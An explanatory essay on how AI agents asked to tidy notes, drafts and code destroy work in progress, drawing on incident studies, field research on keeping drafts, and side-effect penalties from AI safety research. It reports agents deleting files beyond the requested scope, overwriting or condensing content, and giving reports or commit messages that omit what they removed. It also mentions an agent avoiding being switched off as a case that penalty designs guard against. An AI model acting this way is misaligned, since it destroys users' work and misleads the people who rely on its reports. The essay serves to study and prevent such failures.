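# How AI assistants that tidy notes, drafts and code can destroy work in progress, and what protects it

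## What work in progress is and how an assistant can lose it

Work in progress is material, such as notes, drafts, code or data, that its owner is still using to think or to build something. Much of it consists of intermediate artifacts, which people make on the way to a result, such as a rejected draft, a trial script or a note in a margin. Whether an old draft is still work in progress depends on what its author means to do with it, and the file rarely shows this. The draft may be rubbish, or it may hold a paragraph that the author plans to bring back.

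People now ask AI assistants to summarise such material, reorganise it, refactor it (restructure code without changing what it does) or clean it up. These are reasonable requests. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), three practitioners describe handing mechanical refactoring and cleanup to their assistants. One leaves all refactoring to the assistants, including removing duplicated and dead code and restructuring files. But data loss is the most common harm among the 72 incidents from real use in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), with 32 cases. That count includes all kinds of data loss, not only losses from tidying.

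### A folder and a request

Take an invented case. Mara, a researcher, wants to know why the buses in her city run late, and her project folder looks like this:

| In the folder | What it holds | Why Mara still wants it |
|---|---|---|
| `delays.py` | A script with a working model of the delays and, under it, forty lines of a second model, commented out so that the computer skips them | The second model went wrong on night buses, and she wants to know why |
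| `night.ipynb` | A notebook (a document that mixes code, results and remarks) with a half-run experiment | It is her attempt to find out |
| `notes.md` | Questions that contradict each other: in one line rain causes the evening delays, and ten lines on it can't, because dry weeks are just as bad | She has not made up her mind |
| `intro_1.md`, `intro_2.md` | Two old drafts of a paper's introduction | The first has an argument that she cut and may need again |
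| `together/` | A table of delays on route 12 and a table of roadworks | The delays start in the week the digging does, and she has written this down nowhere |

The commented-out model reflects a common way of working, though it may look careless. *Code Code Evolution* (2022) reports that people who write exploratory notebooks often depend on comments to organise, annotate and save code. *Probing the Design Space* (2025) cites earlier research in which scientists used comments to keep alternative versions.

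Mara types "clean this up" to her assistant. The assistant is an agent, an AI model that uses tools to take actions such as editing files and running commands. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs [large language models] autonomously using tools in a loop". The model itself only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, runs the tool calls and asks the user for approval when its settings require it.

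*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agent Codex works. The harness sends the model the user's request, along with instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with either a final message for the user or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. If it replies with a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the result to the text so far and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final message, which ends the turn, and the agent treats the work as complete.

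In Mara's folder, the agent's first calls might list the files and read them. It then deletes the commented-out model as dead code, along with the notebook and both drafts. It rewrites the notes as a short list of open questions in which rain appears once. It moves the two tables into `data`, the folder where the project's other tables are. In its last message, it reports that it has removed dead code and outdated files, consolidated the notes and put the data in order.

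All of that is true. The folder has reached a clean final state, with no duplicates, dead code, loose files or unresolved notes. A careful colleague might have done the same in a finished project, but Mara has lost something from every row of the table.

Her three-word request also left its scope (the files and changes it covered) unclear. "This" could have meant the script on her screen or the whole folder.

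Even if a user tells an assistant to keep the drafts, that instruction may not protect them later in the session. A model can take in only a limited amount of text per query, called its context window, and a long session with hundreds of tool calls can fill it. The harness, the software that runs the model, then compacts the conversation by replacing it with a shorter version, which can omit the instruction. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. They attributed 28 of them at least partly to instructions lost from the agent's context in this way.

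### What version control holds

Programmers guard against accidents with version control, and Mara uses Git, the usual program for it. A repository is a project folder together with its recorded history. A commit is one entry in that history, a saved copy of the project that she can return to. Her changes since the last commit are uncommitted work. Git collects the contents of the next commit in the index. According to *Recording Changes to the Repository*, a chapter of Git's official handbook, a new file is "untracked" and stays out of every commit until its owner explicitly adds it to the index.

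Suppose Mara made her last commit on Monday. It contains both drafts, the script with only the working model, a shorter notes file and the two tables in their old place in `data`. On Tuesday she wrote the second model and disabled it. On Wednesday she added the line about dry weeks, and on Thursday she moved the tables into `together`. She never added the notebook to Git. Git therefore has perfect copies of the two old drafts, but no copy of the notebook or of anything she did after Monday's commit, including the second model, the doubt about rain and the pairing of the tables.

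Git's glossary calls a working folder "clean" if it matches the current commit and "dirty" if it contains uncommitted modifications. Mara almost certainly didn't mean that, but an assistant could read the request that way, and it could then satisfy it in two opposite ways, by committing everything or by throwing the changes away. Four commands matter for the rest of the story, and they differ a good deal in how much an owner can recover afterwards.

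- `rm`, a general command and not part of Git, deletes the files whose names follow it.
- `git reset --hard` overwrites tracked files with the last committed version and, as Git's manual warns, may overwrite untracked files too.
- `git clean` removes the files that are not under version control, which Git's manual describes as cleaning the folder.
- `git stash` saves the uncommitted changes elsewhere and returns the folder to the last commit; Git's manual recommends it to users who want a clean folder but also want to keep a record of their changes.

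### Four routes of loss

The most straightforward way an assistant can lose work is by deleting a file or a passage inside one. Mara will notice a missing draft when she next looks for it, which may well be the day she needs it. If she runs `git status` sooner, it will list both drafts as deleted. The notebook will be absent from the list of untracked files, which is easy to overlook. The loss of the second model is even harder to detect. She wrote it after Monday's commit and the agent removed it before the next one, so a comparison with Monday's version shows neither change.

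Overwriting a file leaves its name and location unchanged, so someone glancing at the folder wouldn't see the loss. If the agent had run `git reset --hard`, for instance, Monday's notes would have replaced Wednesday's under the same name. Among 207 publicly recorded cases of actual harm or demonstrated attack, Zhong and colleagues counted overwriting and similar damage in 44% and deletion in 39%. Mara would notice the change when she opened the file or when a script behaved differently, but if the script still ran, she would have little reason to check.

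An agent's commit messages also don't reliably show when it has restructured code. *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) found that 36.6% of the refactorings by coding agents were in commits whose messages did not mention refactoring. An owner who asked for a bug fix could also get a restructured file, and find out only by comparing the two versions line by line.

Condensing replaces a source with a summary of it. On disk this is a form of overwriting, but it is treated separately here because the result looks like a neater version of the original. Mara's new notes read "Open question: effect of rain on evening delays". They omit the dry weeks, which were her reason for doubting that rain caused the delays. She would probably be pleased with the new notes at first. She notices the loss weeks later, when she tries to remember her objection and can't be sure she ever wrote it down. The same can happen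 in compaction, where an agent's own conversation is condensed. Anthropic warns that too aggressive a summary can drop "subtle but critical context whose importance only becomes apparent later".

Rearranging preserves every byte but loses the meaning that the placement carried. Anthropic points out that folder hierarchies, names and timestamps help both people and agents understand how and when to use information. Mara's two tables meant something side by side that they don't mean among thirty others. She may never notice the loss, because a search for either table still succeeds. Git won't show it either, because the agent has put both tables back where Monday's commit has them.

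Automatic tests can also miss rearrangement, sometimes by design. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) scores how well a model preserves a document, and for recipes the score doesn't change when the ingredient list is reordered. That is appropriate for recipes, but under a similar score, rearranged tables in Mara's folder would count as intact.

Zhong and colleagues found that real owners noticed the problem at once in 83% of the reports where this was known, later in 10%, and not at all in 8%. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructed 30 episodes from public complaints about coding agents. Nobody described noticing a problem before the action began, 9 people noticed during it, 5 after it but before further effects, and 16 only once damage had occurred. The two results are compatible, because a person can notice a wiped folder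 immediately and still be too late to prevent the loss.

Both samples consist largely of public complaints, and people don't complain about a margin note they don't notice is missing. (The 8% in Zhong and colleagues' data are cases that security researchers reported, typically of silently stolen passwords and keys.) The figures therefore reflect deletion and overwriting much better than the quieter losses from condensing and rearranging, and they probably make losses look more noticeable than they are.

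### Four candidate explanations

Quite different faults could have produced Mara's tidy folder.

One possible explanation is that training has given models a preference for clean final states in themselves, so that they treat a leftover as a defect whether or not anyone complained about it. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (2026) gives reason to be cautious about this explanation. It documents "deletion avoidance", in which models keep code that an edit requires them to remove. The models edited the right file for over 92% of the lines that had to be removed, but removed the exact line in only about half of the cases.

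*RepoClean* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how well agents clean up code. The researchers put old, deleted code back into newer versions of 34 Python projects, where it broke things, and told agents to remove it. GPT-6 Astra, the best of seven models, fully solved 23% of the 200 tasks. Agents left obsolete code in place and also deleted code that the project still needed. On a subset of 40 tasks, the researchers replaced the cleanup instruction with a general request to repair the project, and the share of obsolete lines that the three tested models removed fell by 28 to 37 percentage points.

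A strong, general tendency to tidy should have persisted when the wording changed. But a tendency that appears only when someone asks for tidying would fit the results reasonably well, and that is Mara's situation. Both tests also used code with a known right answer, so neither involved anyone's half-formed thoughts.

The agent may instead have misread the scope, willing to leave Mara's drafts alone but thinking that "this" included them. In 50 of the 290 reports, Zhong and colleagues found an agent that understood the task but went beyond its limits. One was supposed to delete only its own files but deleted all the project's code. The owner's wording can contribute to the mistake. Yan describes thousands of current notes lost after an instruction without punctuation, which a commenter thought was easy to misread.

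A third possibility is a technical slip, where the agent has the right aim but its command does something else, for example because of a missing quotation mark or a character with a special meaning. Zhong and colleagues attribute 27 reports to incorrect use of tools. In practice, technical slips are hard to distinguish from misread scope, because a wrong path could come from either a misunderstanding or a typing error. Of the 67 coding-agent incidents in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, 21 involved the wrong target, such as the wrong path or environment, and only one involved an agent that had left its scope in pursuit of a goal.

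Finally, the model may be unable to preserve content while editing. When reordering the notes, it might reproduce nearly all of them but drop a line by accident rather than to tidy them. Laban and colleagues found that three of the strongest models of early 2026 corrupted an average of 25% of document content over 20 successive edits, through sparse but severe errors.

These explanations predict different patterns of loss. If there is a pull towards tidiness, unfinished-looking material should be lost most often, even where the owner has spelled out the scope. Losses from misread scope should largely stop once she names the files. Slips should affect finished chapters as often as scraps. Losses from inability should increase with the length of the document and the number of edits, including edits unrelated to cleaning. Several of these causes may well operate at once.

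The remedies differ too. Retraining a model not to favor order would do nothing about a missing quotation mark, and a saved copy protects better against that mistake. The question is therefore whether the evidence shows that assistants prefer clean final states at all, or whether misread requests, slips and unreliable editing are enough to explain what people lose.

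## Field studies of why people keep unfinished material

Mara's folder is invented, but many real desks and folders look like it, and researchers have been asking their owners why since at least the early 1980s. The reasons matter because an agent that clears away old drafts and dead code mostly helps its owner if people keep them only because sorting them is a chore. The interviews and logs suggest that people use some of this material heavily and never look at much of the rest, and that an outsider would struggle to tell which is which.

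Nearly all of this research predates AI assistants. It provides evidence about what people use unfinished material for, but not about how often assistants remove it.

### Putting off the decision about where things belong

Filing a paper means deciding where it belongs, and people often aren't ready to decide. Office workers complained about this to Thomas Malone, whose *How Do People Organize Their Desks?* (1983) is an early study that many later ones build on. He found that they left papers in piles partly to avoid the effort of deciding.

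Kidd (1994), in *The Marks are on the Knowledge Worker*, tried to explain why it is hard to decide what to keep. She interviewed 12 people for two to three hours each. They worked at American and European companies in fields such as design, advertising, law, finance and research. She calls them knowledge workers, meaning people whose job is to take in information and let it change how they think. Many had extremely cluttered desks and floors, but changes to this apparent muddle seriously disrupted their work.

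Kidd argues that people can't sensibly file a document until they know what they will use it for, and they don't know that while they are still thinking about it. A consultant might read an article that seems relevant but be unable to say whether it bears on this month's report, a project next year or nothing at all. Filing it under any of these would be a guess, so it stays on the desk, in what Kidd calls a holding pattern, where the consultant may notice it at the right moment. One of her interviewees didn't want to decide up front what to do with a piece of information, but said "I don't want it to disappear".

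Some of them also seemed to think by arranging their papers, moving them around to represent an idea they were still forming. Mara did roughly the same when she put the roadworks next to the delays.

Computers did not remove the problem, as Bernstein, Van Kleek and colleagues found in *Information Scraps* (2008). They interviewed 27 people at five organisations and looked through their notebooks, sticky notes, text files and emails to themselves. They were after "information scraps", pieces of personal information that had ended up outside any tool designed for them, and they catalogued 533. One manager stuck paper notes to his phone, although the phone could store notes and synchronise them, because his organiser program made him choose a type, a category and a deadline for each one. An engineer asked, jokingly, where anyone would put the last two octets of a MAC address. (That is a third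 of the code that identifies a device on a network.)

An agent that sorts this material has to make the decision that its owner put off. Whichever folder it picks, the item looks settled, and the owner loses sight of both the item and the fact that its place was still undecided. In an active project, the folders may also be part of the owner's thinking. Bernstein and colleagues cite research by Jones and others in which people kept adapting the meaning of their project folders as they came to understand the project better. An agent that replaces such folders with a standard structure discards a rough record of how the owner currently understands the project.

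Kidd advised designers to avoid tools that try to "understand" people's information or predict what they want to do with it, since the people themselves can't predict this. Software could hardly read a memo at the time, but her argument doesn't depend on that. A current model can read the whole folder and often make a good guess at what each file is for, but if the consultant hasn't decided what the article is for, there is no right answer to find. An agent could still ask, and "I don't know yet" would be a good reason to leave the article where it is.

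### Reminders and lost threads

Malone also found that people used piles to remind themselves of unfinished tasks. To-dos were the most common kind of scrap that Bernstein and colleagues collected, at 92 of the 533. People put reminders where they would come across them, such as on a laptop's palm rest or in the inbox. A recruiting officer told the researchers, "If it's not in my face, I'll forget it."

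The position of things can also help people resume work they had to leave. Kidd's interviewees described a "where was I?" problem first thing in the morning and after interruptions such as phone calls, when they had to return to a complicated and ill-defined set of ideas. The layout of their desks let them do so quickly. Kidd had also noticed that people sometimes used copies of whiteboards to get back into a line of reasoning rather than to look up a particular fact.

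Programmers also seem to need time to resume work. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber analysed 10,000 recorded sessions of 85 programmers. Coding started within a minute in only 10% of the sessions. This suggests that resuming is slow even when no one has renamed the files. It doesn't show how much of the delay comes from lost cues, since a programmer may have good reasons to read or plan before typing.

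Reminders are especially vulnerable to a tidying agent because they contain so little. The scraps that Bernstein and colleagues collected often consisted of a name, a number or a couple of words, with no verb and no label. One sticky note read "XIA HUA". The interviewers sometimes couldn't work out what a note meant, but the owners could identify the meaning of all but one of the 533 scraps. The researchers checked only for the gist and expected that people would have done worse on details.

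Like the interviewers, an agent that finds a file containing two words has little to help it decide whether the file is a reminder or rubbish. If it deletes the file, the owner may forget the task. The owner may also forget if the agent copies the words exactly into a neat list called `tasks.md`, because the file worked as a reminder by being where the owner would keep seeing it.

Kidd's interviewees also used their piles to show others how much progress they had made, since thinking leaves little other visible evidence. Tidying the desk removes this evidence too, but a list of finished documents would probably serve the same purpose.

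### Alternatives within reach

People who explore a problem by writing code keep old attempts because they expect to go back to them. Kery, Horvath and Myers studied this habit among data scientists in *Variolite* (2017) before building a prototype editor that stores several versions of a passage of code. They interviewed 10 university researchers, reviewing their code and folders with them where possible, and then surveyed 60 more people who explore data by programming.

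In the survey, 79% said they commented out code often or very often, and 70% kept commented-out code to reuse later. Respondents also copied whole files, 72% of them at least occasionally, and made three or four versions of a file on average. One interviewee described a personal kind of version control, in which you comment out a large section, rewrite it and keep the original "in case the new version kind of sucks".

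Keeping old and new versions of code in the same file is practical because a programmer can switch between them by moving a few comment marks, and 56% of respondents used comments to control which code ran. The programmer can also quickly see which versions exist. Kery and colleagues point out that conventional version control works on whole files and keeps the old versions out of sight. People often wanted to compare alternatives much smaller than a file, sometimes only a line or a single value.

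People who keep old code in their current files often keep it nowhere else. Nine of the 10 interviewees used version control for other work, but only three used it for exploratory analysis, and 48% of the survey respondents didn't use it for that. Some interviewees said they had no need to go back to earlier code, even though they were keeping a lot of it. When the interviewers pressed them, some explained that everything they might want was already in their files, commented out or copied.

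So the block that looks like dead code may be the backup. For about half of the people in this survey, Git doesn't have a copy of everything worth keeping, though an agent that follows ordinary software practice could reasonably assume it does.

Yoon and Myers (2014), in *A longitudinal study of programmers' backtracking*, measured how often programmers return code to an earlier state. They traced each element of the code through 1,460 hours of detailed editing logs from 21 people and counted 15,095 such returns, or 10.3 an hour. In 34% of cases the programmer deleted or retyped the code by hand. Selective backtracking, where the programmer reverts one change but keeps later ones, made up 9.5% of the total, and the editor's ordinary undo command could not have done it.

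The high rate in the logs is good evidence that programmers often reverse their changes, but much weaker evidence that they need leftover code from a month ago. A reversal could be as small as a single character, so the total probably includes many trivial corrections along with reversals thousands of characters long. The total also combines two operations. Yoon and Myers, in *An exploratory study of backtracking strategies used by developers*, had earlier described backtracking as either removing code that one has inserted or restoring code that one has removed. Only restoring depends on the old code having survived somewhere, or on the programmer remembering it.

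Mara's cleaned-up script would run just as well as before, but she would lose the comparison. To study the failed model, she would have to rewrite it from memory, and she might not reproduce the same mistakes.

### Records of what didn't work

People also keep code they may never run again, to keep track of what they have already tried. In Kery and colleagues' survey, 44% used comments for this. Rule, Tabard and Hollan (2018) found the same habit among users of computational notebooks, the kind of document that holds Mara's half-run experiment. They interviewed 15 academic data analysts at the University of California, San Diego, with a recent notebook open during each interview.

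The analysts returned to old notebooks to check what they had tried, including failed attempts, and to work out how they had reached a result. They kept earlier versions of figures in case an adviser preferred them. One was reluctant to delete a messy notebook because "I might not even remember if I had something in there". This is a sound reason to keep a file. The analyst can't say what the notebook is for and so couldn't have told an assistant to protect it.

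Ideally, a record of a dead end would include the reason the attempt failed, but notebooks rarely do this. Rule and colleagues also examined 145 academic notebooks that were public on GitHub, a website for hosting code. Among those with explanatory text beyond headings, the text described the steps of the analysis in 88% but explained the reasoning in only 34%. Comments inside the code explained the reasoning even less often, in 10% of the notebooks that had them. Half of the notebooks with comments used them to switch alternative pieces of code on and off.

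The leftover code is therefore often the only trace of why the analyst chose one method over another, so even an accurate summary is a poor substitute for it. An agent that condenses such a notebook into its findings has no written explanation of that choice to preserve, and it is most likely to cut the failed runs because they don't look like findings.

The order in which someone ran the code can also matter. Notebooks are divided into blocks, called cells, which the user can run in any order. Rule and colleagues collected 1.23 million public notebooks, about 95% of all those on GitHub in July 2017. Of the notebooks with computed output, 43.9% had cells that were run in an order other than top to bottom, which means the analyst had gone back to an earlier step. The researchers treat this figure as a lower bound, since some people will have rerun their notebooks from the top before publishing.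 Restarting a notebook and running it from the top is a normal way of tidying it, but an assistant that does this erases the record of the original order and could produce different results.

Notebooks aren't reliable archives, even when no assistant touches them. When an analyst overwrites a cell and runs it again, the notebook doesn't automatically keep the old version. One interviewee had wanted Jupyter, the notebook program, to track everything they did and was sad that it didn't. People often lose the record of their own dead ends, so it would be unfair to judge an agent against a perfect record that nobody had.

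### How far these samples reach

Kidd interviewed 12 people, and Rule and colleagues interviewed 15 at a single university. Interviews on this scale can show that a practice exists and what reasons people give for it, but not what share of people work this way. Kidd wrote that she was taking a risk by generalising and was looking for counter-evidence. The findings are somewhat more convincing because people surrounded by paper and people writing Python two decades later gave such similar reasons.

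Kery and colleagues had bigger samples, but they recruited survey respondents through data-science websites and by emailing acquaintances, so people with strong feelings about messy code may have been more likely to answer. For the interviews, they chose mostly experienced programmers with training in computer science, so it is hard to generalise to, say, biologists who taught themselves to code. But unfamiliarity with version control can be ruled out as the reason for its low use, because nearly all of the interviewees were using it elsewhere.

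*Finders/keepers* covers 420 volunteer users of the note-taking tool List-it over two years. These users, who presumably like taking notes, used it for reminders, reference, activity logs and brainstorming, and to keep things of sentimental value. They differed considerably in what they kept, and the researchers describe these differences as mixtures of four strategies, so an agent that had learned one user's habits couldn't safely apply them to another.

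People also describe their own habits inaccurately. Bernstein and colleagues saw only what participants chose to show them, and suspected that some had left out their most embarrassing mess. One participant said she always moved her sticky notes into her task list, until the interviewers pointed out several that had been sitting there for some time.

### What the mess costs

People never reopen much of what they keep. One of Kidd's interviewees took many notes but "very seldom" used them, because the benefit came from rephrasing what they heard. Kidd also cites an unpublished survey of 28 research workers, in which 64% kept their notes for years and 44% of those, or about eight people, rarely referred back to them. The participants in *Information Scraps* regularly consulted only a few of their scraps. Code may be different, since 46% of Kery and colleagues' respondents often reused code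 from the same project.

Kidd explains this by arguing that once a document has changed how someone thinks, it has served its purpose and can be discarded. She doesn't attribute it to laziness. Her title refers to this idea that the valuable marks are on the worker, not on the page. If Kidd is right, deleting Mara's notes a year after she has made up her mind about rain would do her almost no harm, but if they were deleted this week she would lose a good deal, even though the file would be identical in both cases. An agent can read the file's date but can only guess whether its owner has finished thinking.

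If the benefit of notes comes from writing them, as Kidd suggests, then someone whose assistant took perfect notes for them would have the text but miss most of the benefit. Kidd's evidence is a handful of interviews and some earlier research on note-taking, so I would treat this as a plausible idea more than a finding.

Whittaker and Hirschberg (2001) studied which papers people kept when their office moved. Working notes for current projects made up 17% of the archives they kept, and many of these notes were handwritten and irreplaceable. People who filed their paper had larger archives than people who piled it, and looked at them less. The researchers had expected the opposite, because filers evaluate and sort documents as they come in. They suspected premature filing, in which people clear their desks by filing things that later prove to be of little value, then hesitate to throw them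 out because of the effort spent filing them.

So an assistant that files everything might just build the filers' archive faster instead of solving the problem. But the 17% figure also weakens the case for treating every scrap as precious, because most of the paper wasn't working notes. The 533 scraps that Bernstein and colleagues studied show a similar pattern. Their owners described 16 as works in progress, and adding brainstorms, ideas, debugging notes and mathematical scratch work brings the total to 39, or 7%. Most of the rest were things like to-dos, phone numbers and instructions. An agent that deleted a password could do real harm, but it wouldn't destroy anyone's thinking.

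Mess also makes things hard to find, and people overestimate their ability to find them. When asked whether they had trouble finding scraps again, several participants answered curtly, for example "I just remember", but participants usually then spent considerable time hunting for the ones they wanted to show. An administrative assistant kept contact details in a notebook, a desk calendar and a small address book, depending on which was nearest, and had to rummage when she forgot where something was. In their study of people who pile documents in offices, Buttfield-Addison, Lueg and Manning (2009) also treat piling as having difficulties that better tools could ease.

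In code, clutter can hide errors. One of Kery and colleagues' interviewees fixed a bug in one version of her code, but when she needed to return to an earlier version, she had lost track of which versions had the fix. Inconsistent alternatives caused at least minor problems for 74% of the survey respondents and significant problems for 35%. Similar names caused at least minor problems for 83%. Revisiting old projects was a significant problem for 67%, which weakens the case for keeping everything for later.

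Whether to keep a leftover therefore depends on how likely its owner is to need it, how hard it would be to recreate, and how much confusion it causes. Disk space hardly matters. Moving a failed model out of the main script would spare Mara most of the confusion and still leave her a record of the attempt, but a reminder moved out of sight would no longer remind her. Even an agent that never deletes anything probably can't tidy all four kinds of material safely in the same way.

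### Disorder as such

People sometimes defend messy desks by citing an experiment by Vohs and colleagues (2013), but it tested only whether a messy room affects creativity. They put 48 people in either a tidy or a messy room and asked them to think of new uses for ping-pong balls. People in the messy room had about as many ideas as those in the tidy room, but judges rated their ideas as more creative. *Workspace Disorder Does Not Influence Creativity and Executive Functions* (Manzi and colleagues, 2019) reports a later test that found no such effect.

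A small effect that a later test failed to find is weak evidence. Even if it had held up, it would have little bearing on tidying assistants, because the mess in that room belonged to the experimenters and contained nobody's reminders or abandoned drafts. Mara's folder is useful to her because its particular items do things that a random heap of other people's paper would not.

### Owners who want it tidied

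Few of the people in these studies were proud of their mess. Bernstein and colleagues' interviewees became embarrassed when discussing the disorganised parts of their workspace, and several apologised for the state of their office or computer desktop. A few had accepted the mess, including an engineer who loved her messy notebook. Every analyst Rule and colleagues interviewed felt their notebooks needed cleaning, and they spoke of "ugly code" and "dirty tricks". There is no reason to doubt that people who ask an assistant to clean up mean it.

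But much of what these people called cleaning was adding things. The analysts added tables of contents, numbered their sections and wrote down what a reader should conclude from a chart. A manager in *Information Scraps* copied all his handwritten meeting notes into emails, filling in the gaps so that the notes would still make sense sixty days later. He could do this because he had been at the meetings. An agent working only from his notes could easily shorten them, but to fill in the gaps it would have to ask him or make something up.

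The analysts also found it hard to use one notebook as both a full record and a presentation. One described a trade-off between documenting every step and tracking only the latest state of the question. The analyst who was reluctant to delete the messy notebook planned to make a new version for publication, with descriptions of everything and no "fooling around" in it. That plan would leave the original untouched, which is more cautious than what Mara's agent did.

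People can overlook hidden material even when nothing has been deleted. Rule, Drosos and colleagues (2018) tested a feature that folds away parts of a notebook, in a lab study and in a trial lasting several weeks. Folding helped both authors and collaborators navigate and understand the notebook, but collaborators sometimes overlooked the folded sections. When an agent does the folding, the owner may overlook them too, because unlike an author who folds a section, the owner may not know it is there.

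## Theories of why an agent disturbs what its goal leaves out

The field studies explain why people keep leftovers, but not why an agent would remove the useful ones. Safety research on reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by giving it a numerical reward, offers one answer. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over, because it loses no reward by breaking the vase and going around would take longer.

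An objective that covers only some features of the world in effect gives no weight to the rest, so an agent optimising it may cause major damage for even a tiny gain on the features it covers. A designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but no one can list everything else the agent should not damage. Amodei and colleagues also expect side effects to be harmful on average, because the existing state of the world may already reflect what people want.

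### A tidiness goal

Suppose Mara's agent tries to minimize a score that counts the duplicates, blocks of dead code, loose files and unresolved notes in her folder. It could delete her failed second model or move it to a labelled file of old attempts. Either action lowers the score by one, whether or not Mara needs the model later. Deleting takes fewer steps, so if each step carries even a small penalty, the agent will delete the model.

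So an agent scored on tidiness could destroy a user's drafts without any preference for tidiness beyond that score. Indifference and a preference for clean final states predict different behavior when the request has nothing to do with tidying. Indifference predicts damage only to whatever is in the way of the goal. If an agent fixing a bug deletes two old drafts in another file, a preference for clean final states would explain the deletion, but indifference would not.

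The vase is an imperfect analogy because it is merely in the robot's path, while the drafts are part of the mess an agent with a tidiness goal is meant to clear. Amodei and colleagues give an example closer to Mara's case, an office-cleaning robot that should throw out stray candy wrappers but put aside stray cellphones, which might belong to someone. They also warn that a robot rewarded for a room free of messes might just cover them up. An agent that moves every loose file into a folder called `misc` does much the same.

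### Putting a price on damage

Several proposed remedies subtract a penalty from the reward for the task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, $a_t$ is the agent's action and $r$ is the task reward. The penalty $d$ measures how far the next state, $s_{t+1}$, deviates from a baseline state, $s'_{t+1}$, and $\beta$ is the penalty's weight. The designer wants $\beta$ high enough to protect the vase, but low enough that an agent asked for an omelette will still break eggs.

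One simple choice for $d$ is how hard it is to get back to the baseline. This fails once the task requires something irreversible, because that action already incurs the maximum penalty and further damage adds nothing to it. An agent that had permanently deleted one file on request could then delete the others without any further penalty.

Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues introduced, instead counts how many possible states the agent has put out of reach:

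$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(\mathrm{Reach}(s'_t;s)-\mathrm{Reach}(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

$S$ is the set of all states, and $|S|$ is the number of states. $\mathrm{Reach}(x;y)$ measures how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$. If the best route takes $N$ steps, $\mathrm{Reach}(x;y)$ equals $\gamma_r^N$ (averaged over chance outcomes), where the discount $\gamma_r$ is a number between 0 and 1. If there is no route, it is 0. Taking the maximum with 0 counts only losses.

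With $\gamma_r=0.99$, a draft that takes five steps to restore from an archive still has a reachability of about 0.95, while a deleted draft with no copy has 0. That difference is sensible, but the measure barely accounts for a file's use as a reminder. Moving the two-word file out of sight is easy to reverse, so the penalty is tiny, even though the owner may now forget the task.

In *Conservative Agency* (2019), Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli look at goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals:

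$$R_{AUP}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

$R$ is the reward for the task, and $i$ runs over the other goals. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total reward, with later rewards counting for less, that the agent could earn under goal $i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued that goal as well as possible. $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the denominator keeps the penalty on a comparable scale across situations.

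The designers don't need to know the right goal. A broken vase gets in the way of every goal that involves the vase, and the one they forgot to specify may be among them. In gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares, five randomly generated goals were enough to make the agent avoid damage. The penalty counts gains as well as losses, because otherwise an agent could avoid being switched off, and so keep its ability to act, without a penalty. Counting gains can also discourage useful changes, such as adding a table of contents that makes Mara's notes easier to work with.

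A third approach rewards the agent for leaving future jobs possible. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, add this term to the task reward:

$$r_{\text{future}}(s)=\beta\,D(s)\sum_i P(i)\,V_i(s)$$

Here $s$ is the current state. Each future task $i$ is to reach a particular state, and $P(i)$ is the probability that it comes next. $V_i(s)$ is how well the agent could do task $i$ from $s$. It is the expected value of $\gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps the task takes and $\gamma$ is again a discount between 0 and 1, or 0 if the task is impossible. $D$ is $1-\gamma$ until the current task ends and 1 once it has ended. $\beta$ is the weight of future tasks relative to the current one.

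This fits Mara's case well. Her next task might be to finish the experiment in `night.ipynb`, and she can't do that if the notebook is gone. But the researchers gave every possible state the same probability, so a folder of random letters would count as much as one with the finished experiment. They suggest learning better probabilities from human feedback.

They tested the method on a puzzle in which an agent collects coins and can push boxes into corners where they get permanently stuck. With two boxes, an agent without the extra term caused two side effects per episode. An agent rewarded for being able to return to its starting state also caused two, because collecting a coin already made returning impossible. The future-task agent caused none. With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory. An approximation caused about one side effect per episode, while the agent without the extra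 term caused three.

### What to compare with

All of these penalties need a baseline, and an obvious one is the initial state of the world. Amodei and colleagues warned that an agent penalised for distance from the initial state would resist everyone else's changes too. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in 2018 with a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Agents using relative reachability or attainable utility with this baseline took the dish off the belt to prevent the customer from eating it, because eating it was irreversible.

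Suppose Mara cuts a paragraph from `notes.md` while her agent is still working in the folder. An agent penalised for differences from the original folder would have a reason to put the paragraph back, even though the penalty was meant to protect her work.

Comparing the result with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing solves this problem, since Mara would have cut the paragraph anyway. But it creates another problem, called offsetting. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. Under several versions of the penalty, it then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. An agent asked to rescue a file from a nightly deletion job could collect its reward and then return the file to be deleted.

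The stepwise baseline avoids this by comparing the result only with what would have happened if the agent had skipped its latest action, but it has trouble with delayed effects. If the agent moves Mara's drafts to a temporary folder that the computer empties overnight, the drafts still exist just after the move, so the designer has to add a forecast of what happens next. Even then, as Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in 2020, the agent is penalized for the predicted loss when it moves the drafts but has no reason to move them back afterwards, because their loss has become the default outcome.

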